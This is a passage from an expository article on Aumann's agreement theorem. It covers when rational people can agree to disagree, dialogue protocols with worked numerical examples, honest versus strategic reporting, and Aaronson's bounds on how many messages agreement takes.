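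The prior itself must also be common knowledge. In another of Lederman's examples, it is common knowledge that two people have the same prior, but not which one, and they agree to disagree, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. Such uncertainty seems reasonable. Lederman, for one, is unsure whether the uniquely rational prior, if there is one, would give a probability below one half to the hypothesis that spacetime is supersymmetric. A defender of the theorem could reply that people who are unsure which prior is right should use an average of the candidates as their prior, but they would all have to weight the candidates in the same way, which again assumes a common prior.

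### Knowing what one knows

The third premise is that people always know what they know and what they don't, but perception is often too imprecise for that. Here is a simplified version of an example that Lederman adapts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An experimenter picks one of six rectangles at random and shows it to Ann from a distance. The rectangles form two groups, each with one middle rectangle and two outer ones. Ann cannot tell an outer rectangle from the middle one in its group, or the two middle ones from each other, but she can distinguish every other pair. Ben knows all this but doesn't see the rectangle.

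If Ann sees an outer rectangle, she considers two rectangles possible, one of which is outer. If she sees a middle one, she considers four possible, two of which are outer. Either way, she assigns probability 1/2 to the rectangle being outer. Ben assigns 2/3, because four of the six rectangles are outer. Neither posterior depends on which rectangle the experimenter picks, so both are common knowledge.

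When Ann sees an outer rectangle, she knows that it is not the middle one from the other group. But she thinks it might be the middle one from its own group, and if it were, she wouldn't know that it was not the other group's middle one. So she knows something without knowing that she knows it. Averaging over her cells, as in Aumann's proof, no longer works because the sets of rectangles she considers possible overlap. Across her six possible views, each middle rectangle appears four times and each outer one only twice.

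Lederman's full version adds two outcomes in which Ann sees a card that narrows down the possibilities, and she then knows exactly what she knows. Even in those outcomes, she and Ben agree to disagree, with probabilities of 1/2 and 5/8, because Ben can't rule out that she is unsure exactly what she knows.

However, the theorem needs only part of the premise. Suppose Ann knows there is a fire when an alarm rings, but draws no conclusion when it is silent. When it is silent, she doesn't know that there is a fire, and doesn't notice that she doesn't know. As Bonanno and Nehring explain, Samet proved in 1990 that the theorem still holds for such people if they know only truths and always know what they know. Ann's possibilities overlap, since she considers a fire possible in both cases. But any overlap consists of complete possibility sets on which her posterior is the same, so one can subtract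 whatever has been counted twice. This doesn't work for the rectangles. Geanakoplos found an even weaker condition in 1989.

### Being certain of something false

Collins (1997), in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, objects to the part of the premise that says people learn only truths. Rational people sometimes have misleading or false information, and avoiding it takes luck as well as rationality.

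His example has three equally likely possibilities, such as a prize being in box 1, 2 or 3. Ben becomes certain that the prize is not in box 3, and would have done so wherever it was. Ann knows this, so she learns nothing from his certainty. She gives box 1 a probability of 1/3 and he gives it 1/2, and both numbers are common knowledge. The prize is in fact in box 1, so neither believes anything false, and the disagreement only requires Ann to think that Ben might be mistaken.

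Collins concludes that people like Ann and Ben cannot have the same prior. If Ben had initially given box 3 a probability of 1/3, he would also have given a probability of 1/3 to later becoming certain of something false. Many Bayesians consider this incoherent, because they think people should already hold any opinion they know they will hold later. On this view, Ben must give box 3 zero probability from the start. Ann has no reason to do the same, since the possible mistake is Ben's. Each person could make different mistakes, so each needs a different prior. Collins therefore calls the agreement theorem correct but vacuous.

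Lederman disagrees about the prior, arguing that people should adopt their future opinions in advance only if they are sure that their evidence will be accurate. Someone who might misread a dial can't be sure of that. Ben can therefore start with the same prior as Ann and still end up disagreeing with her, because he has treated something that could have been false as certain.

According to Collins, Geanakoplos once suggested saving the theorem by describing evidence so cautiously that it can't be false. On this approach, Ben should update on the fact that box 3 *seems* empty to him. Since it would seem empty wherever the prize was, he would stay at 1/3 and agree with Ann. Collins objects that philosophers have tried and failed to translate statements about physical objects into statements about how things seem. But Ben needs only a probability that the box is empty given that it seems so,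 which doesn't require a translation. A stronger objection is that Ben could hardly ever be certain of anything outside his own mind. This may suit an ideal reasoner, but most people treat many such things as certain.

### Talking about different events

People sometimes seem to disagree because they use words differently. In *Ambiguous Language and Consensus* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets show that people can agree to disagree even with a common prior if the same sentence can describe different events for different people. Suppose Ann and Ben both give tomorrow a 50% chance of being dry, a 25% chance of drizzle and a 25% chance of heavy rain. If Ann counts drizzle as rain and Ben doesn't, she will say that the chance of rain is 50% and he will say 25%. They can resolve this by defining "rain", but only if they notice the problem. Words like "guilty" and "safe" are much harder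 to define.

### Are real disagreements dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson believe that most of the premises can be relaxed without much effect. For example, people don't need to know every logical truth or be free of bias, as long as they have a "rational core" that treats their own impressions as fallible data, much as a chief executive might correct for unreliable reports from her staff. Differing priors are the exception, since they allow disagreements of any size. Cowen and Hanson suggest that most real disagreements come from priors that tell each person that he reasons better than others. Small accidents of mood or framing then lead people to different opinions, and each person trusts his own over the others'.

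Cowen and Hanson cite evidence of self-flattery. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Yet people readily criticise others for flattering themselves. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people violate standards of rationality that they apply to others. They do not mean that people lie about their opinions. They think self-deception usually hides the violation.

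Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare people free of self-flattery must be. If only one person in 10,000 were free of it, and each of two billion people had 100 long conversations with random others, about 1,000 pairs of these people would have met. Each pair should no longer have any disagreements that stem from self-flattery. Cowen and Hanson know of no pairs like this, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships, and conclude that people free of self-flattery must be extremely rare, unless they can't recognise each other.

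The theorem alone does not support this conclusion. Lederman's examples show that people can disagree without different priors and without flattering themselves. Ann is right to ignore what Ben says about the die, because he would have said the same thing for any roll. Cowen and Hanson accept that people could also avoid the charge of dishonesty by admitting that they trust their own priors and no longer criticising others for doing the same. It is also unclear what standard people apply when they criticise others. Somebody who objects to a school administrator giving his own son an award may only object to favouritism and have no view on which priors are rational.

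The surveys are better evidence, because doubts about other people's reasoning can explain why Ann disagrees with Ben, but not why nearly everyone doubts others more than themselves. Self-flattery plausibly explains that pattern, and probably many disagreements, but it can't be assumed in any particular case. A juror who holds out against eleven others may be overrating her own judgement, or she may have good reason to think they would have voted the same way whatever the evidence.

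## How exchanging opinions produces agreement

Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how posteriors become common knowledge. As the coin example showed, announcing posteriors can change them, so people may have to announce new ones repeatedly. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that when both information partitions are finite, this process always ends, with both people in agreement.

Their procedure amounts to keeping a public list of the states that nobody's words have ruled out. At first the list contains every state. Ann and Ben then take turns, and every turn has the same steps:

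1. The speaker looks at the states in her own cell that are still on the list and works out the probability of $E$ among them.
2. She announces that number.
3. Both people strike out every state in which she would have announced a different number.
4. The listener updates on the shorter list and becomes the next speaker.

In symbols, let $S_t$ be the list before announcement $t$, let $i$ be the speaker, and let $w^*$ be the true state. At any state $w$ on the list, the speaker would announce

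$$r_t(w) = P(E \mid \Pi_i(w) \cap S_t),$$

and the new list $S_{t+1}$ contains the states in $S_t$ where $r_t(w) = r_t(w^*)$. The true state always stays on the list, because the speaker really did announce what she would announce there.

### A dialogue with nine states

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and the event is $E = \{3, 4\}$. Ann's partition is $\{1,2,3\}, \{4,5,6\}, \{7,8,9\}$, and Ben's is $\{1,2,3,4\}, \{5,6,7,8\}, \{9\}$. The true state is 1, and Ann speaks first.

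| Speaker | Announcement | States struck out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ann considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible, and one of them is in $E$, so she announces 1/3. She would also have announced 1/3 in states 4, 5 or 6, but 0 in states 7, 8 or 9.

Ben already knew that the state was not 7, 8 or 9. He considers 1, 2, 3 and 4 possible, two of which are in $E$, so he announces 1/2. In state 5 or 6, Ann's announcement would have narrowed his cell to those two states, and he would have announced 0.

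This doesn't affect Ann, who already knew that the state was not 5 or 6, so she says 1/3 again. Her answer lets Ben rule out state 4. In that state, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as possibilities, Ben's answer would have eliminated 5 and 6, and she would now be certain of $E$. Ben is left with 1, 2 and 3, so he changes his answer to 1/3. His new answer rules out no more states, because he would have given it in all three.

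Ann could have achieved the same by saying nothing on her second turn, if Ben took her silence to mean she hadn't changed her mind. Polemarchakis (2016), in *Rational Dialogs*, treats silence this way, but warns that the two people must be able to tell one round from the next, which may be impossible if both stay silent.

### Why the dialogue stops

Each announcement either shortens the list or leaves it unchanged. The list is finite, so it can only get shorter a finite number of times, and eventually Ann and Ben each make an announcement that strikes out nothing. Let $S$ be the list at that point.

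Ann's announcement ruled out no states, so she would have announced the same number, $a$, in every state in $S$. The remaining parts of her cells make up $S$, and her posterior is $a$ in each part. Averaging over the parts gives $a = P(E \mid S)$. Ben would likewise have announced the same number, $b$, throughout $S$, so $b = P(E \mid S)$ and therefore $a = b$. From then on, they both keep announcing this number. This is Aumann's proof with $S$ in place of $M$.

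The proof also works with infinitely many states, as long as each person has finitely many cells, because an announcement eliminates states only by removing whole cells of the speaker's partition, or what remains of them. Polemarchakis shows that the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of cells the first speaker starts with. If an announcement she makes after her first turn eliminates nothing, the dialogue ends, because Ben's last announcement left only states in which he would repeat it. Each of her later turns before the end must therefore eliminate at least one of her cells. This bound is enormous for realistic problems, though people can get close to agreement much sooner.

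The argument assumes that during the dialogue people learn only from the announcements. Hanson (2002) points out in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that they may never converge if they keep receiving new private information between turns.

The order of speaking can also matter. If Ben had started in the nine-state example, the announcements would have been 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, with the same result. But Polemarchakis gives an example in which the consensus depends on who goes first. Suppose Ann learns the row and Ben learns the column of a table with six equally likely cells. With one half chosen for the last entry, the probabilities of the event are:

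| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The truth is in the top left cell. If Ann starts, she says 1/3. She would have said 1/2 in row 2, so Ben, who already knows the column, learns the row. He says 1, and Ann agrees. If Ben starts, he says 1/2. He would have said the same in column 2, so Ann can rule out only column 3. She then says 1/2 too. She would have said that in either row, so Ben learns nothing from her answer and they stop at 1/2, although their combined evidence proves that the event happened.

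### Repeating the same disagreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed in 1982 that for any number $n$, two people can repeat the same conflicting opinions for $n - 1$ rounds and then agree in the next one. Changing the event in the nine-state example to $\{1, 5, 9\}$, while keeping the partitions and the true state the same, produces such a dialogue with $n = 3$.

| Round | Ann announces | Struck out | Ben announces | Struck out |
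|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | none | 1/4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 7, 8 | 1/4 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 1/3 | none |

Each of Ann's cells contains exactly one state in the event, so her first announcement reveals nothing. Ben would have said 1 in state 9, so his answer of 1/4 rules it out. With state 9 gone, Ann would have said 0 in states 7 and 8, so her next announcement rules out both. Ben would then have said 1/2 in states 5 and 6, since only those two would have remained possible for him, so his next announcement rules them out. In state 4, Ann would then have been certain of the state and would have said 0, so her next announcement rules it out too. Ben now gives the event a probability of 1/3.

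Every announcement between the first and the last ruled out some possibilities, just as the diners learned something from each ring of the cook's bell even though nobody moved. An onlooker who heard only the numbers might miss this and think that two stubborn people were ignoring each other until one gave in.

The same pattern works for any $n$. There are $n^2$ states, and each of Ann's cells contains $n$ consecutive states. Each of Ben's contains $n + 1$, except his last, which contains one. The event consists of the first state in each of Ben's cells. If the true state is 1, Ann says $1/n$ and Ben says $1/(n+1)$ for $n - 1$ rounds, and both say $1/n$ in round $n$.

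### Almost any transcript could be rational

These two opinions get closer together as $n$ grows, but conversations between rational people can also be much more erratic. In 2023 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with one exception, any finite sequence of alternating opinions can come from two rational people with a common prior. For example, a speaker can be 99.9999% sure of something and then 99.9999% sure of the opposite. The exception is that if somebody announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, and neither can change their opinion afterwards. Being certain amounts to claiming a proof, so if the other person still disagrees, at least one of them is not rational.

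In their example dialogue, the opinions are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The two people agree for four announcements, and then both triple their estimate although neither has said anything new. The table below gives the example in whole numbers, with 176 equally likely states. Ann learns the row and Ben learns the column. States in the event are labelled "yes" and the rest "no", and the true state is one of the nine "yes" states in the top left.

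| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | | 24 no | | |
| Row 2 | | 3 yes | 9 no | | |
| Row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 12 yes | | 36 no |
| Row 5 | | 33 no | 3 no | 12 yes | |

A quarter of the states in every row are "yes", so Ann's first 1/4 reveals nothing. Ben's 1/4 eliminates columns 4 and 5, where he would have said 1 or 0. Rows 4 and 5 now each contain only "yes" states or only "no" states, so Ann's second 1/4 eliminates them. Columns 2 and 3 then also each contain only "yes" states or only "no" states, so Ben's second 1/4 eliminates them. Only the 12 states in the top left remain in Ann's row. Nine of them are "yes", so she says 3/4, and Ben agrees.

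The proof builds such tables backwards. It starts with the final opinion, here nine "yes" states and three "no" states that neither person can tell apart. To add an earlier opinion, it adds states to each of that speaker's cells until every cell gives the required probability, so that announcing it reveals nothing. In any added state, the listener must be certain that the event happened or certain that it didn't. When he replies with a probability other than 0 or 1, both people can rule out the added states, and the rest of the dialogue continues as before. Repeating this step produces a dialogue of any length.

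The theorem also covers conversations with an expert, someone whose opinion would stay the same even if she had everyone's information. The expert can repeat the same number throughout while the other person's opinion changes arbitrarily before matching it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis see this pattern in some of Plato's dialogues, where the person talking with Socrates first moves further from the right answer.

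They find the theorem comforting in a time of polarised debate, since people who seem to be talking nonsense may be reasoning well. But people who are reasoning badly can use the same excuse. The theorem shows only that some set of states and partitions would make a given conversation rational, and these may have nothing to do with what the speakers could have observed.

### Dialogues that never end

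In *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022) asked whether an infinitely long transcript could prove that two people, Ann and Ben, have different priors. In the paper's model, Ann and Ben make their announcements simultaneously, and there can be infinitely many states.

The argument starts with one person who keeps learning. If Ann's probability for an event rises from $p$ to $p'$, she must have learned something to which she had given a probability of at most $p/p'$. To go from 1/3 to 2/3, for example, she must learn something she considered at most 50% likely. The same limit applies when she goes back to 1/3, because her probability that the event did *not* happen then rises from 1/3 to 2/3. She would initially have given ten of these moves back and forth a probability of less than one in a thousand, and the probability that they continue forever is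 zero.

Di Tillio and colleagues set aside dialogues that have zero probability, since without this restriction any two sequences of opinions strictly between 0 and 1 would be possible. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be Ann's and Ben's opinions in round $k$, and suppose that these stay at least some fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Suppose also that each sequence is one that a single learner could produce with positive probability. Then the two sequences can form a dialogue between people with a common prior exactly when

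$$\sum_{k} |p_k - q_k| < \infty,$$

that is, when their disagreements add up to a finite total. If Ann says 1/4 forever and Ben says 3/4 forever, they can't have the same prior.

Two people's opinions can converge to the same number even if no common prior could have produced them. Suppose Ann's opinions are 1/2, 1/2, 5/12, 5/12, 23/60 and so on, while Ben's, from the second round, are 1/6, 1/6, 13/60, 13/60 and so on. Ann's fall and Ben's rise, and both approach about 0.307. From the second round, the gaps between them are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Either sequence is possible for somebody learning alone, but people with a common prior would have to converge faster.

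The test can only rule out a common prior, because Ann and Ben might have different priors even if the sum is finite. No one can apply it to a real conversation either, because every finite part of a dialogue that fails the test is compatible with a common prior.

A reader with only a transcript therefore can't prove that the speakers are irrational, unless one of them was certain and the other disagreed, or one of them abandoned a certainty. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis connect this to Alan Turing's proposal that judges could tell machines from people by reading what they say. They think telling them apart this way may be harder than Turing hoped.

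However, a possible transcript can still be unlikely. Ann and Ben's conversation in the 176-state example happens in only 12 of the states, or about 7% of the time. Someone who moves from 99.9999% to 0.0001% must have learned something she had given about a one-in-a-million chance. If she does this every week, she is almost certainly not updating correctly.

Anyone who knows the partitions in the first nine-state example knows what each speaker could have observed, and can therefore check every announcement. In state 1, only one dialogue is correct. When language models debate, converging answers alone don't show that the models are updating as the theorem requires. To test this, experimenters need to control what information each model receives.

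### Predicting the reply

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann tells him that she thinks it's 90%. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* uses this example to explain a result of Hanson's, according to which Ann should expect Ben's new estimate to be 90% on average. He might go to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Most people would expect him to move much less, perhaps to 10% or 15%.

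The reason is again averaging. Across all the states still on the list in which Ann would have said 90%, the probability of the event is 90%. After hearing Ann, Ben knows that the true state is one of these, and his own information divides them into smaller groups. His posterior varies from group to group, but its average over all the groups is still 90%.

This average covers every state in which Ann would have said the same thing, so an outsider who shares their prior and knows only what they have said should expect it. Aaronson says that Ann expects it too, which isn't always right, because she may know more than she has said. When Ann first says 1/3 in the nine-state example with the event $\{3, 4\}$, six states remain. Ben will say 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1/3. But Ann knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she is certain he will say 1/2.

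Hanson proved that if people have a common prior, a speaker can never reliably tell a listener whether his future opinion will be higher or lower than her current one. Suppose Ann says, "One third, and I expect your answer to be higher than mine." In state 4, 5 or 6 she would have expected Ben's answer to be lower on average, so when he hears her forecast he rules out those states and moves to exactly 1/3, which makes the forecast wrong.

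The result applies at any point in a conversation, even while Ben is receiving new private information. Hanson therefore considers it easier to test than theorems about where a conversation ends, though still far from easy. Real arguments seem to violate it all the time. Anyone listening to Ann and Ben discuss quantum computers would expect Ben's next estimate to be below 90%, and would tell him so.

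Different priors are one possible explanation. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when two people have different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other's opinion closer, on average, to his or her own prior. Suppose Ann starts at 80% and Ben at 20%, and they are about to see the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. Ben will move to 50% if the result is positive and to about 6% if it is negative. Ann thinks a positive result is 68% likely, so she expects him to end at about 36% on average. She would expect that average to be 80% only if the test were perfect.

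### Inference, bargaining and averaging

Ben moves towards Ann's number only because it is evidence of what she has seen. Two people haggling over a used car also take turns naming numbers until they name the same one, but each offer depends on what the person wants and how long he is willing to hold out. A buyer may raise his offer just to close the deal, and a juror who moves halfway towards the others to be reasonable is bargaining too. Davis writes in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* that honest Bayesians should reach the same answer because it is the answer, and not because they are cooperating.

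The statistician Morris DeGroot described another route to consensus in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including her own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. If all the weights are positive, the opinions converge to a single number.

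Suppose Ann is at 1/3 and Ben at 1/2, as in the first nine-state example. Ann gives her own opinion a weight of 3/4 and Ben's 1/4, while Ben weights both equally. After one round Ann is at 3/8 and Ben at 5/12, so the gap is a quarter of what it was, and it shrinks by the same factor in every later round. They approach 7/18, or about 39%, whereas the Bayesian consensus was 1/3. With different weights they would have approached a different value between 1/3 and 1/2, whatever their evidence.

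A Bayesian can move outside the range of opinions that people already hold, which an averager can never do. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, works through the emails between Bonanno and Nehring's two scientists. After the first email, the second scientist can rule out one of the seven laws, so he moves from 71% to 88%, above the 86% the other scientist had held. The two later settle at 78%.

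The two methods also treat repetition differently. If Ann keeps saying 1/3, an averager moves a little closer to 1/3 each time. A Bayesian moves only if Ann might have changed her answer by now. In the first nine-state example, Ben moved after Ann repeated herself because she would have changed her answer in state 4. If he had already known that the state was not 4, her repetition would not have moved him. Averaging is much easier to follow, though, because averagers don't need to know what anybody else could have observed.

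### Honest reports

The procedure assumes that people announce their posteriors sincerely, and that this is common knowledge. Di Tillio and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that the two people aren't competing, and that each faces a decision whose result depends only on whether the event happened. Neither person then gains from misleading the other, and a false announcement would distort the replies that the speaker wants to learn from.

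If a speaker lies, striking out states can eliminate the true one. Suppose that in the first nine-state example the true state is 1, so the event did not happen, but Ann wants Ben to believe it did. She honestly says 1/3, he says 1/2, and she then lies and says 1. An honest Ann would have said this only in state 4, so Ben strikes out states 1, 2 and 3 and becomes certain that the event happened. An honest conversation in state 4 would have produced the same transcript of 1/3, 1/2, 1, 1, so nobody can detect the lie by reading it.

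Politeness causes a different problem. Suppose Ann says 1/2 on her second turn just to match Ben. If she were honest, she would have said either 1/3 or 1, so no remaining state fits her answer, and Ben can't use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs. To interpret her answer, he needs a larger set of states that includes the possibility that she is being polite. But if she might say 1/2 out of politeness whatever she has seen, he learns little from her agreement.

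People with conflicting interests can still communicate, but less precisely. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what an informed adviser can credibly tell someone who knows that their interests differ. Suppose Ann knows a percentage that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she wants Ben's estimate to be ten points too high. If Ben believed her, she would add ten points, and if he subtracted ten to correct for that, she would add twenty. She can credibly tell him only whether the figure is above or below 30%. Ben then estimates 65% or 15%, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the figure is exactly 30%, Ann would like him to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates. She therefore prefers the lower estimate when the figure is below 30% and the higher one when it is above, so she has no reason to lie about which side it is on. Ben can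 learn nothing more exact from her, and they will usually go on disagreeing about the figure.

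## How many messages agreement takes

Polemarchakis's limit on the length of a dialogue, the number of cells the first speaker starts with, is far too large to be useful. Someone who has learned the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions may have $2^{100}$ cells. Aaronson proved that Ann and Ben can agree without telling each other everything they know, which nobody has time to do. He had expected to find that no shorter conversation would be enough, which might have explained why honest people disagree.

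His result concerns approximate agreement. If Ann's posterior is $a$ and Ben's is $b$, they *(ε, δ)-agree* when

$$P(|a-b| > \varepsilon) \le \delta,$$

where $P$ is the common prior. If they take turns announcing their posteriors, they reach this point after at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

Suppose two people are discussing whether the sea will rise by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. For a 75% chance that their probability estimates end up within 25 percentage points of each other, they need at most 64 messages, or about an hour at one message a minute. For a 90% chance of being within 10 points, they need at most 1,000 messages, and for a 99% chance of being within one point, at most a million.

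These limits stay the same however much evidence Ann and Ben have. By contrast, if they each hold $n$ bits of data and want to compute a randomly chosen function of all of it to within 1/10, they typically have to exchange about $n$ bits. Agreement takes less communication because their estimates only have to match each other, not the pooled posterior.

### Why disagreement runs out

The proof tracks how accurate Ann and Ben expect to be, measured by squared error. When Ann gives an event probability 1/3, her squared error is $(1 - 1/3)^2 = 4/9$ if the event happens and 1/9 if it doesn't. Her expected squared error is the average of her squared error over all states, weighted by the prior.

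Once Ann has announced $a$, Ben knows what her number reveals and also has his own evidence. Across the states where she would have said $a$, his new posteriors average to $a$, as in Hanson's result about predicting the reply. They may be scattered around it, and the more scattered they are, the more Ben's evidence adds to what Ann said. His expected squared error is lower than hers by exactly the average squared distance between their posteriors:

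$$\text{error}(a) - \text{error}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big].$$

If they don't yet (ε, δ)-agree, the distance exceeds ε with probability greater than δ, so the right-hand side is greater than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Ben then speaks, and if they still disagree, Ann's error drops below his by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Expected squared error always lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such drops. Someone who knows only an event's prior probability $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. Ann's starting error is no larger than that, so a quarter of Aaronson's number is enough, and the hour-long conversation needs only 16 messages.

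In the nine-state example with the event $\{3, 4\}$, Ann's expected squared error is 4/27 before anyone speaks. Ben's is 3/27 after he hears her, and Ann's is 2/27 after she hears his reply. After her second announcement, Ben's is also 2/27. This is no lower than Ann's, so they must now agree in every state.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The probability $1-\delta$ is calculated from the common prior, so before they start talking, Ann and Ben should each assign at least that probability to ending up within ε of each other. As Aaronson notes, people in real arguments rarely expect this. If Ann and Ben's shared prior is badly wrong, they may both have considered the true state almost impossible, and the theorem doesn't limit how long they disagree in that state. Aaronson conjectured that in some cases, any method that brings people within ε in every state must use a number of bits proportional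 to the amount of evidence. Exact agreement can require them to exchange everything they know.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, only that Ann and Ben will be close at some point. In some cases they nearly agree for a long time before another message makes them disagree more.

### Saying only "high", "low" or "medium"

A posterior can have infinitely many decimal places, so even a few messages could contain a lot of information. Aaronson ruled this out by adding an observer, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Ann and Ben can both work out Charlie's current estimate. The speaker sends a two-bit message instead of her exact posterior. She says "high" if her posterior is more than ε/4 above Charlie's estimate, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

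In state 1 of the nine-state example, with ε = 0.2, Charlie's estimate starts at 2/9. It rises to 1/3 when Ann says "high" and to 1/2 when Ben says "high". Ann then says "low", and Charlie's estimate returns to 1/3. Ben then says "medium". These words rule out the same states as the numbers did.

The method works because if Ann and Ben differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie by more than ε/2. When that person says "high" or "low", Charlie moves by at least ε/4 and his expected squared error falls. If the other person speaks first, the message may bring Ann and Ben closer to Charlie, but only by changing somebody's estimate substantially, which also reduces expected squared error. The number of messages is still proportional to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. The constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce.

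### A dialogue that takes nearly that long

Some dialogues need almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages. In Aaronson's example, Ann and Ben each toss a row of coins in private and want to estimate a quantity that depends on all of them. The quantity starts at 1/2 and goes up by 2ε if Ann's first coin is heads, or down by 2ε if it is tails. Ann's first coin is then compared with Ben's first, Ben's first with Ann's second, Ann's second with Ben's second, and so on. The quantity goes up by 2ε for each match and down by 2ε for each mismatch.

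Ann's first estimate reveals her first coin. Ben can now compare it with his own first coin, which moves his estimate 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals that coin, so Ann can compare it with her second, which moves her estimate 2ε away from his. Each message settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, until they run out of coins. The rows can be as long as a logarithmic factor short of $1/\varepsilon^2$ coins before the quantity is likely to go below 0 or above 1.

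In this example, Ann and Ben could agree much faster by deliberately adding noise to their messages. For an even chance of agreeing within ε, each sends one message reporting about 11 coins. They nearly always report the first coin truthfully, but each later report is more likely to be random, and the last is completely random. Aaronson calls this the attenuated protocol. In the ordinary dialogue, whoever has just listened is always 2ε away from the speaker. Gradually increasing the randomness splits that gap into 11 small pieces, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. The number of coins doesn't depend on ε, so closer agreement takes no extra communication here.

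It is unclear how much such tricks can reduce communication in general. The only lower limit Aaronson could prove for all possible methods was proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, far below $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Who must hear whom

Larger groups are not much harder to analyse if everyone hears every announcement. Private conversations make the analysis harder. If Ann talks to Ben and Ben then talks to Cat, Cat doesn't know what Ann said, so she can explain the number Ben gives her in several ways.

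The computer scientists Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki studied this problem in a 1990 paper. Krasucki's 1988 dissertation, *Knowledge, consensus and communication*, which Parikh supervised, sets out the proofs and counterexamples. A protocol is *fair* if a chain of people links anyone to anyone else, with each person in the chain reporting to the next indefinitely. For example, Ann can keep reporting to Ben, Ben to Cat and Cat to Ann. Under a fair protocol, people with a common prior who announce their posteriors always end up with the same posterior.

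To see why, suppose the three have reached a point where nobody learns anything more. Take the lowest posterior Ann holds in any state, say 20%. Ben already knows whether she is at 20%, so the states where she is at 20% make up whole cells of his partition. His posteriors in those cells average to 20%, so his lowest is 20% or less. By the same reasoning, Cat's lowest can't be above Ben's, and Ann's can't be above Cat's, so all three have a lowest posterior of 20%. Since Ben never goes below 20%, an average of 20% means he is at exactly 20% whenever Ann is. Likewise, Cat is at 20% whenever Ben is, and Ann is whenever Cat is, so all three are at 20% in the same states. Setting those states aside and repeating the argument with the next lowest posterior shows that they agree in every state.

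People who exchange messages privately may never agree if they announce decisions instead of probabilities, even when they all follow one rule that obeys the sure-thing principle. Krasucki's counterexample has eight states, which one can picture as the outcomes of three coin tosses. Ann sees coins 1 and 2, Ben sees 1 and 3, and Cat sees 2 and 3. Under their rule, Ann chooses plan 1 or 2 depending on coin 1, Ben chooses plan 3 or 4 depending on coin 3, and Cat chooses plan 5 or 6 depending on coin 2. Ann tells Ben her plan, Ben tells Cat his, and Cat tells Ann hers. Each plan reveals only a coin that the listener can already see, so they can repeat these messages forever without learning anything or agreeing. If they announced their plans to the whole group, all three would immediately know how every coin landed.

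Krasucki found that consensus is certain in a group of any size if the rule assigns a number to each body of information, and combining two separate bodies with different numbers always gives a number strictly between them. Probabilities meet this condition. If the combined number can equal one of the originals, three people still always agree, but four may not. According to Ménager's *Consensus, communication and knowledge*, Krasucki proved in 1996 that the sure-thing principle is enough to guarantee consensus when the network has no loops, as when Ann and Cat each talk only with Ben.

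Debaters who give their most probable answer also end up agreeing, as long as they all break ties in the same way. Once nobody is learning, each listener knows the speaker's answer and could copy it, so he must be right at least as often as the speaker. If the debaters form a loop, with each listening to the one before, they must all be right equally often. A listener therefore never finds another answer strictly more probable than the one he hears. Any remaining disagreement is between equally probable answers, and a shared rule for ties, such as alphabetical order, removes it.

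People who agree after private conversations may not know that they all agree. *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* shows that a fair protocol may not make everyone's announcements common knowledge, contrary to earlier claims. The announcements do become common knowledge if each person also passes on the latest announcement she knows of from everybody else. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2011), in *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol*, show that a group may never agree if its members have even slightly different information about who talks to whom.

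Aaronson's bound for $N$ people is proportional to

$$\frac{N d^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the *diameter* of the network, the largest number of steps needed to get a message from one person to another. In his protocol, estimates spread outwards from one person to everybody and then flow back. If two people differ by ε, some neighbours on the path between them must differ by at least ε/(2d). Squaring this smaller gap produces the $d^2$. With 100 people who all talk through one central person, the diameter is 2. If they instead sit in a circle and talk only to their neighbours, it is 50, and the bound is 625 times as large. It applies to each pair separately, so for a probability of $1-\delta$ that all pairs agree at once, one must replace δ with $\delta/N^2$.

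### How much computation agreement takes

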